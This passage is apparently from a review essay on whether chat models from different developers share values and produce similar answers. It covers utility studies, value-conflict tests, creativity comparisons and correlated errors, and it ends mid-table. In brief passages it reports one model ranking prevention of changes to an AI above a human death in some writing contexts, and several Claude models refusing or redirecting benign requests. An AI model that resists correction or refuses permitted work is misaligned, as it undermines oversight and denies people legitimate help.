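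The paper does not test this cross-family claim. The models it lists are all chat models, so both pretraining and post-training could have shaped them. More capable models also tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more elaborate post-training, so a developer's preference data could produce the same trend.

Some of the convergence may also come from measurement. If two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9 but half the variance in each measured list is noise, the lists will correlate at 0.45, compared with about 0.86 if 5 percent is noise. Weaker models choose less coherently, which makes their measurements noisier, so measured similarity would rise with capability even if no model's values changed. The similarity measure is also uncentred, so it includes rankings that any competent reader would share, such as curing a child above receiving a kayak.

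The method can detect real disagreement, though. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. On a map based on 150 US policy proposals, which also included these simulated politicians, most chat models were close together. This clustering agrees with the results of the political questionnaires and is harder to explain by the questions having obvious answers.

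### Do the rankings survive a change of question?

Models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first, which could mean that they are not comparing the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, also made the utilities fit much better in many models. This is good evidence for their reading, at least in capable models. But if a weak model answers "A" to nearly everything, averaging will flatten its utilities and make it look unlike other models, whatever its preferences.

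The forced choice is a bigger problem for the most widely quoted result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a four-point scale, on which GPT-4o had to favour one country's lives, with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o valued some countries' lives above others on the first scale but valued them equally on the second. A forced choice can magnify a slight leaning that the model would not act on if it could decline to choose. It could also make two models that both treat lives equally when allowed to look different, only because they break ties differently.

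Mazeika and colleagues checked that utilities stay stable when the question changes in language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or follows a long stretch of unrelated code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They used 50 outcomes and let the models reason before answering.

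The overall order of outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. The changes were largest for animals, human lives and the model's own survival, and smallest for world events such as nuclear war. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, compared with two regions in video scripts and none in the other three tasks.

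So a difference between two models on a question like this may hold for essays but not for news articles. Their agreement on the broad order is much more reliable, but common sense could explain it. The models also shared some context effects. In a separate test of which countries have better "vibes" or more beautiful people, all five shifted towards the Global South when writing video scripts and towards the Global North when given no task.

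*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit, which confirms that each model has a coherent ranking within a subject such as animals or policy. But the paper didn't test whether the seven models' rankings resemble one another. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test this either, since they compared each model with itself. The convergence result therefore still lacks a direct replication.

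### Three hundred thousand conflicts of values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models. They started from the 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* had found in Claude's conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 write user requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. They also had the models write versions in which the user strongly favours one value. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. In another, the user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. After filtering, about 300,000 distinct requests remained.

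Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0, which strongly opposes the value, to 6, which strongly favours it. A language model then placed the twelve real answers on that scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve placements, taken for whichever of the two values divides the models more:

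$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(r_1^{v}, \ldots, r_{12}^{v}\right)$$

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high. Six models at 1 and six at 4 would give exactly 1.5. A group can reach that score only if at least two of its models are three or more points apart.

In more than 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so this count would be high even if each pair rarely disagreed. If every pair disagreed on 2 percent of requests, independently of the others, 74 percent of requests would contain a disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000 requests, nearly a quarter of the total, which is a more informative figure. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, but the result rules out the idea that chat models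 share one complete set of priorities.

The researchers asked Claude 4 Opus which values distinguished each answer to a high-disagreement request from the other eleven answers. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. There was no clear pattern by developer for business effectiveness, personal growth or social equity, though some models expressed business effectiveness up to 4.5 times as often as others.

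Asking only for distinctive values has much the same effect as centring, so these counts don't show how large the differences are. The judge, Claude 4 Opus, might also bias the counts by finding ethical responsibility more often in answers that resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues' work on model judges would suggest.

When a user asked for a letter in the voice of their dead father, three Claude models declined to write as him, though most other models raised no objection. A student who wanted code for an assignment due the next day got tutoring instead from three Claude models. When an undecided voter demanded a one-sided recommendation, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, both Democrats. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from the other models most often, Grok largely because it complied with requests that others resisted and Claude because it applied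 stricter moral standards.

### Ten dilemmas and 23 models

Mitic and colleagues used far fewer dilemmas but tested each one more thoroughly. They chose five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) and wrote one dilemma for each of the ten possible pairs. Mistral Large, which was not among the tested models, reworded each dilemma twenty times. Each model answered all 21 versions of each dilemma with the options in both orders, for a total of 420 queries per model. A choice counted only if the model picked the same value in both orders, and the main comparison includes the 23 of 27 models that did so at least 70 percent of the time.

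A value's weight is its share of these consistent choices. GPT-5, for example, has weights of 0.39 for safety, 0.21 for equity, 0.20 for helpfulness, 0.19 for honesty and zero for autonomy. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so a value that won every time would normally get about 0.4, which means GPT-5 chose safety almost whenever it could. This also helps explain why, as Mitic and colleagues point out, no model gives any value a weight above one half.

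Nine models put safety first, seven honesty and seven equity. None put helpfulness or autonomy first.

| Family | Safety first | Honesty first | Equity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table's labels are less certain than they look. In five models, the weights of the top two values differ by less than the study's standard error of 0.035. Claude Opus 4.6 is labeled as putting safety first, but its weights for safety and honesty are equal to three decimal places.

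The two empty columns are more striking because all six families share them. Mitic and colleagues gave the same ten dilemmas to 1,649 Americans, of whom 19 percent put autonomy first and 18 percent helpfulness. The highest weight on autonomy in any model was 0.16. This doesn't necessarily mean that models disregard users' wishes, because the results depend heavily on the options in each dilemma. In one, a user with little savings wants a resignation letter after a bad day. In the helpful option, the model talks through the finances first but still writes whatever the user decides. Models chose this option 98 percent of the time and people 64 percent.

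A dilemma about satire is better evidence of a shared limit. A writer wants a sketch that exaggerates male stereotypes to expose how people treat women at work. Most people (74 percent) wanted the assistant to write it as planned, but models did so in only 30 percent of their consistent choices and otherwise suggested replacing the stereotypes. Human consensus can't explain the models' preference, because most people reject it. Still, this single dilemma is used to represent every conflict between autonomy and equity.

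Models also tend to be more extreme than people when both lean the same way. Human majorities on the ten dilemmas ranged from 52 to 74 percent, while models often reached 90 percent or more on the same side. Mitic and colleagues estimate that the models' profiles fill about 2 percent of the space that people's profiles do. That figure exaggerates the difference because it is a volume in four dimensions, where a group that varies 39 percent as much as people in each direction fills only about 2 percent of the space. It also compares 23 models with 1,649 people. With 23 people and equally precise measurements, the figure rises to 23 percent, or about 70 percent of the human spread in each direction. Measurement noise at that precision inflates the variety in both groups, so the true gap is probably wider.

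In five of the six model families, all but Grok, the newest version gives autonomy less weight than the oldest, and the drop is concentrated in the low-stakes dilemmas about resignation and satire. GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek all moved towards safety and equity and away from honesty and autonomy. The trend is statistically significant if families with more versions count for more (p = 0.013), but not if all six count equally (p = 0.18). Rival companies' models could be moving in the same direction because of something shared in post-training, such as similar safety data or similar worries about reputation. The shift could also come from newer web text entering everyone's pretraining, and Mitic and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

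### Developer, base model or written specification

The two studies differ on how much the developer matters. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that the values expressed by Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet were moderately correlated, as were those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, while those of Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped barely more than chance. But these are a few selected pairs. Developers are much harder to recognize from the value weights in Mitic and colleagues. For 17 of the 23 models, the model with the most similar weights comes from another developer, compared with about 19 expected if the developer made no difference. Four of the six exceptions are Llama models. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 differ by no more than 0.023 on any value, whereas GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 differ by 0.12 on safety and 0.16 on equity.

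Part of the explanation may be that Mitic and colleagues compare several generations of models, and changes over time hide what a developer's models have in common. The answer format also matters, because a free response shows which considerations a model tends to mention and how it refuses, and developers may shape those habits more consistently than a choice between two options. Later regressions on shared developer are a better test because they use many more pairs of models.

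A shared specification doesn't guarantee agreement. OpenAI's published Model Spec covers all five OpenAI models in the study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, yet the models disagreed strongly with one another on 26,295 requests, counted after near-duplicates were removed. Many of these requests involve cases where the Spec is unclear or its principles conflict. For instance, models are supposed to assume good intentions but also to avoid enabling harm, and these principles conflict when a user requests risky information that has a plausible research use. In a sample of requests that divided the OpenAI models, judges found all five in breach or doubtful 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for random requests. The judges, three models from three companies, agreed on whether an answer complied in only 68 to 77 percent of cases. A specification could still produce agreement where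 its rules are clear, but a study that concentrates on conflicts will mostly miss this effect.

Some disagreements between models from the same company have little to do with values. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus.

It is unclear how much the base model matters, because the leading companies rarely disclose which of their models share one. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B probably do, since Meta released no new base model with version 3.3. Their weights differ by no more than 0.011 on any value, but Meta also did the post-training for both, so a shared base and a shared post-training team would explain the match equally well.

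## Open-ended answers: similar ideas, recognizable styles

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions that limit the answer to a rating, a vote or a choice between options. Users more often ask chat models to write, explain or advise, and these requests have many acceptable answers. If models from different companies still give the same ones, a questionnaire's format can't be the reason. But free text is harder to compare, because any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar.

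### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept about 26,000 English requests that have no single right answer, which they named Infinity-Chat. More than half of these requests ask for creative writing, and many of the others ask for explanations, ideas or help in learning a skill. For the main experiment, the researchers picked 100 requests that human checkers had confirmed to be open-ended and gave them to more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper covers in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of random variation in wording.

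The researchers measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They scored each pair of answers by the cosine similarity of their lists. When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection, nearly all of them to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

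The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models wrote 1,250 answers, which formed two groups on a two-dimensional chart of their embeddings: a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Models sometimes used the same wording, too. Asked to describe slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both were from Alibaba's Qwen line, so that match is not evidence of agreement between companies.

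Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data pipelines, or that synthetic data from one model may have ended up in the training data of others. They didn't test either explanation, and because they compared only models that follow instructions, their results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. They also noticed that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's commercial Qwen models tend to resemble other companies' models more than most models do. This could be because other developers train on GPT's answers, but a model that gives typical answers would also resemble the others.

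The study suggests that reward models may be another reason that chat models give similar answers. Several hundred answers each received quality ratings from 25 people, who often disagreed. Scores from reward models and other automatic raters correlated less closely with the average human rating among answers of similar quality. If a reward model consistently scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will push the chat model towards that answer. But the drop in correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because removing the very good and very bad cases nearly always lowers a correlation.

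### Similar compared with what?

The 0.1 baseline is too low to show that answers with a similarity of 0.8 share an idea, because it comes from comparing answers to unrelated requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might call time a river and another might call it a thief. Their similarity is the amount to expect from answers that share a subject, a language, a rough length and a chatbot's tone, but not an idea.

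Schaeffer and colleagues measured this baseline in two ways, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the models they studied. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and sort them by core idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level above which Jiang and colleagues had described answers as converging.

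The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose two models' answers have an average similarity of 0.78. Measured from a baseline of 0.11, they have covered 75 percent of the distance to identity:

$$\frac{0.78-0.11}{1-0.11}\approx 0.75$$

Measured from a baseline of 0.71, they have covered only 24 percent of it:

$$\frac{0.78-0.71}{1-0.71}\approx 0.24$$

This is the same correction that Goel and colleagues apply to models' test answers, with a different idea of what counts as chance.

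Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate among different-idea pairs. But this ratio uses pairs of answers from the same model, so it is mainly evidence that each model repeats itself. The averages for pairs of different models, which range from 0.71 to 0.82, are more relevant to agreement between companies. The lowest are barely above the stricter baseline and the highest are well above it, although this comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different models and requests.

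The stricter baseline may also be too strict, because it comes from answers that chat models wrote. If all chat models share a writing style, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for an effect of style by comparing answers to different requests. Two such answers had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so a model's own style adds almost nothing to the similarity when the topics differ. This check can't rule out a style common to all models, or an effect of style when the topic is the same. Answers written by people would resolve the question, but neither study includes them.

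In another of the original measurements, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to each request and found that about eight different models had written them. If every model had its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is therefore closer to the result for fully distinct models than to the result for a random mixture, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people writing independently.

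### How many answers mention a river

Counting ideas avoids most of the trouble with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. The next most common were a sculptor (18 percent), a pickpocket (16 percent) and a weaver (14 percent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85 percent used a river.

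The older answers from 43 models were even more concentrated. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of them, thieves in 4.5 percent, and weaving in 3.3 percent. One idea dominates and the others are rare, so there is no second cluster. The original two-dimensional chart appeared to show one because such charts discard most of the variation. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of it. Jiang and colleagues now describe their two groups more cautiously, as regions that stand out on the chart.

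So the description was wrong, but correcting it makes the sameness more striking. Two answers drawn at random from the new set will both mention a river about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent in the older set.

Time is an unusually favorable example, though. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics in advance, including love, ambition, travel and the internet, and each model repeated itself most on the topic of time. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea made up about 48 percent of the answers that Claude could classify. That is a large share for a request with no right answer, but about half of those answers gave other ideas.

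People may also favor the river metaphor. Heraclitus used it 2,500 years ago, and a model that had learned human habits perfectly might mention rivers as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test whether people favor it with a small survey of online workers, but dropped the survey because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The models can produce other ideas. When they were prompted to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, however, and more answers could not be classified. This suggests that at least some of the similarity lies in what models say by default. That matters for identifying the cause, because training can change a default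 without removing the alternatives.

### Content and form

A single similarity score also combines what an answer says with how it says it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers explaining what a linear graph is in mathematics. One is long, with headings, a correct definition and a list of applications, while the other is short and gives a definition that contradicts its own example. The embedding similarity is 0.85, but readers rated the pair's overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

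In a wider test, eight readers judged 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their judgments of similar meaning and at only 0.14 with their judgments of similar form. A method that matches the answers sentence by sentence correlated better with the judgments of meaning, at 0.61. Embeddings are good at detecting that two texts are on the same subject, but less good at detecting whether they make the same points.

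For their main comparison, Qiu and colleagues took 300 requests from Infinity-Chat and removed instructions about style or format, such as a demand for bullet points. They collected repeated answers from 18 models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano and several generations of Gemma and Qwen. After they discarded irrelevant and incomplete answers, 279 requests remained, with at least 30 usable answers from every model. They compared the answers on 25 measures, ranging from content and grammar to headings and stock phrases.

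Each measure gives three average distances. $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the distance between two answers by one model to the same request, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between answers by two different models to the same request, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between random answers drawn from all requests and models. Qiu and colleagues combine them into a normalized similarity:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

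If two models' answers are as close as one model's own answers, $N$ is 1. If they are as far apart as random answers, $N$ is 0. For embeddings, the within-model, between-model and random distances are 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so

$$N = \frac{0.895-0.176}{0.895-0.101} = \frac{0.719}{0.794} \approx 0.91$$

Stock endings, such as an offer to answer further questions, give a very different result. Here the distance is the share of pairs in which one answer has such an ending and the other lacks it. That share is 10.0 percent within a model, 30.4 percent between models and 32.7 percent for random pairs, so

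$$N = \frac{0.327-0.304}{0.327-0.100} = \frac{0.023}{0.227} \approx 0.10$$

The measures below run from the most shared to the most specific to each model.

| What Qiu and colleagues compared | N |
|---|---|
| General content (embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Mix of emotions expressed | 0.80 |
| Concreteness of the words | 0.78 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 0.72 |
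| Whether the answer uses lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Use of bold and italics | 0.36 |
| Exact wording (overlap of short phrases) | 0.34 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.33 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Stock openings | 0.12 |
| Stock endings | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models "say similar things in different words". The order of the measures in the table supports this, but the size of the gap between content and style depends heavily on $D_{\text{random}}$. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so their content is bound to be far apart, and any two competent writers would get a high $N$ for content. Whether an answer ends with an offer of help depends much more on the model than on the request, so on that measure random pairs are hardly farther apart than other pairs from different models. A stricter baseline would make $N$ for content much lower. For example,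 if answers with different ideas had an average distance of 0.25 on this embedding model, $N$ for general content would fall from 0.91 to about 0.50. Qiu and colleagues advise using $N$ only to rank the measures.

The unnormalized distances avoid this difficulty. By the embedding measure, answers from two different models are 74 percent farther apart than two answers from the same model. Different models' answers therefore differ even in general content, though the difference looks small compared with the distance between unrelated texts.

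### Are models becoming more alike?

The same distinction between content and form helps explain why two studies seem to disagree about the trend. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from twelve developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked each model to list unusual uses for ten everyday objects and to answer the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. They measured the embedding distance between answers from different developers' models released at about the same time.

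On the task about objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction is fairly solid, because the researchers drew one model per developer for each period 1,000 times, and every draw showed a decline on both tasks. The cause of the smaller decline is unclear. Early models may have strayed from the request more often, in which case better instruction-following alone would bring the answers closer together.

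Qiu and colleagues studied 15 open models, one per year from each of five families, released between 2024 and 2026. They too found that the embedding distance between models fell, in their case by 10 percent. But the distance in sentence-by-sentence content rose by almost 10 percent, and overlap in exact wording declined slightly. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Models became more alike in whether they use lists, but much less alike in whether they end with a stock phrase.

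Each model's own answers became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models. A user who asks one assistant the same question five times will therefore get less variety than in 2024. Answers from five different assistants may be more similar in general content but less similar in their details. Most of these models were small enough to download and run cheaply, so the largest commercial models may have changed differently.

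### How a classifier tells the models apart

If models differ reliably in form, a classifier should be able to tell which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new answers, compared with 20 percent by guessing.

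The researchers removed different kinds of information to see what the classifier relied on. When they stripped out punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a newly trained classifier was still right 89 percent of the time. When they kept formatting such as headings, lists and bold type but replaced all the text with a placeholder, accuracy was 73 percent. Even with only the first token of an answer, accuracy was about 50 percent. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", for instance, while Claude more often began with "according to the text" or "based on the text".

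The models could still have the same ideas. Two poets could compare time to a river in every poem and still be easy to tell apart if only one of them used commas. A classifier can also combine many weak clues. Suppose an answer contains 101 independent clues to which of two models wrote it, and each clue is right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote will be right about 98 percent of the time. High accuracy shows that the differences are consistent, but not that they are large or that a user would care about them.

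Sun and colleagues argue that the differences go beyond style, because they survive rewriting. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers, accuracy was still 91 percent, and after translation into Chinese it was 92 percent. But a paraphrase keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, which could identify the model even if every model has the same main idea. Summaries discard most of that, so they are a better test. They lowered accuracy to 58 percent, still nearly three times the rate of guessing, so the models probably do choose somewhat different things to say. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models are less alike in the content of their sentences than in their general subject matter.

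The study also includes a small experiment relevant to whether post-training or the base model matters more. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two models apart 59.8 percent of the time, compared with the 96.5 percent the researchers report without this shared training. Chance would be 50 percent. They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, once on answers from Llama's chat model and once on answers from Gemma's. A classifier told the two resulting models apart 98.9 percent of the time.

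Fine-tuning data affected style far more than the base model did, at least in models of this size. Base models have recognizable styles, and a classifier identified which of four had written a text 87 percent of the time, but training two base models on the same dialogues removed most of the difference between them. These results don't settle whether the same is true of values, because copying a teacher's phrases and formatting is simpler than adopting its priorities, and the experiment didn't test the models' opinions.

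Sun and colleagues also left one model at a time out of the classifier's training data, then used the classifier to match that model's answers to the remaining models. It assigned 83 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and most of Claude's and Gemini's too. Developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers, or on web text full of them. But the classifier has to choose one of the models it was trained to recognize, so this shows only which model was most similar, and even that model may still have been quite different.

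### What people write when given the same task

None of these comparisons shows whether models are more alike than people would be. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to a set of models. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. In one test, respondents list creative uses for an object such as a fork or a pair of pants. In another, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next one that comes to mind. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

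They measured how far apart two models' answers were on average, and how far apart two people's answers were, using embedding distances.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than the people's on every test, though individually they scored about as high for originality. An assistant can therefore seem creative to each user while giving all of them much the same ideas.

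The format of the answers accounts for part of this gap. If every model writes four-word phrases that start with a verb, the embeddings will look similar even if the phrases mean different things. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the distance rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which cuts the gap roughly in half but still leaves a large difference. Offering the models $200 in the prompt for the boldest answers raised their distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below that of people. Some of the online participants may have used chatbots, but that would have made the human answers more alike. Answers from in-person studies run before chatbots were common were also about as varied.

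In the study, five chat models from Meta's Llama line were on average almost as far apart (0.441) as models from different developers (0.445). On this test, having the same developer added little to the resemblance that all the models share. This is weak evidence against a strong developer effect, because it comes from only five models in one family. The Llama models also came in different sizes and versions, so the result does not test how similar two models are when they start from the same checkpoint.

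*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares numerical answers, so it needs no embeddings. In the study, 500 people and 26 models estimated amounts that the law leaves to judgment, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the other half gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but their spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models clustered more tightly. Most models answered 24 hours to the landlord question, as if this were a fixed rule. The same rule may have been in all their training data, in which case this kind of agreement would reflect shared knowledge more than shared values.

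Models agreed less with people on some politically sensitive questions. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. The models also disagreed among themselves more than people did on this question, so models don't always converge where they differ from people.

The largest human comparison, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is directly about values. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 of the study's 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing, and picked the best of four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers had selected two answers that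 leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values and a balanced one in between. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

The scales come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found two main dimensions in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. To someone grieving, for example, a chatbot might mention the support of their faith or say that healing takes time. The other dimension runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

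In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread in every direction. The researchers then had 21 models write their own answers to the same requests, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer leaned more towards a given value than the balanced one did. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 percent of people scored within the region the models covered. This figure describes the range of scores, not the share of the models' answers that people would have liked.

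As with the advice dilemmas, some of the variation among people is noise, because each person made only a few choices. People who clicked at random would also tend to score near the middle. Neither problem explains why 21 models from different developers all lean the same way. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' labels in 80 to 91 percent of cases, so its errors are unlikely to explain the shared lean either, unless it consistently misclassifies a chatbot's usual tone as secular values.

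The people in the study didn't share this lean, so human consensus is a poor explanation for it. The lean was weaker when the models answered in French, Italian or Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. If the lean came entirely from English-language post-training and carried over to every language, it would not vary in this way, although post-training itself may be weaker in Hindi. The variation would also fit models picking up part of their outlook from the text available in each language.

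As with the metaphors, the models could produce the alternatives when asked. On average, only 15 percent of a model's sets of four ordinary answers included at least one traditional answer. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", without naming any values, the figure rose to 60 percent.

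## Which shared features predict that two models agree

Some pairs of chat models agree much more than others. Researchers have compared thousands of pairs of released models to find out what the pairs that agree most have in common, such as developer, size or ability. Most of this work uses exam questions because public leaderboards already store every model's answers to them. Exam answers are indirect evidence about values, but they allow much larger comparisons than any opinion survey so far.

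### Why researchers compare wrong answers

Two good students give the same answer to most exam questions because both know the answer. If they also make the same mistakes, a teacher will suspect a common source. On a question with ten options, two students who each pick one of the nine wrong answers at random will match only one time in nine.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) applied this idea to 37 models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. For each pair of models, Bradley kept only the questions both got wrong. Every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, by about 3 standard deviations for the least similar pair and 13 for the median pair. When Bradley grouped the models by their shared errors, proprietary models mostly separated from open ones, and Anthropic's models formed their own group, as did most of Meta's.

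Models can agree more often than random picking predicts, though, simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. When Bradley showed GPT-4o only the options, without the questions, it still chose some far more often than others. If the three wrong options on a question attract 70, 20 and 10 percent of all errors, two models with nothing in common will choose the same option 54 percent of the time when both are wrong, compared with 33 percent under random picking. Some answers marked wrong are also correct. On seven MMLU-Pro questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and six of those questions had a faulty answer key or more than one right answer.

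### Developer, architecture, size and accuracy

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 percent on Helm, compared with 13 and 33 percent for random picking. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and treated the difference from a human rating as each model's error.

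They then ran a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to a pair's agreement when the other features stay the same. The table's units are percentage points for the two leaderboards and correlation between errors for the résumés.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair, average accuracy | 39.8 | 60.2 | 0.65 |
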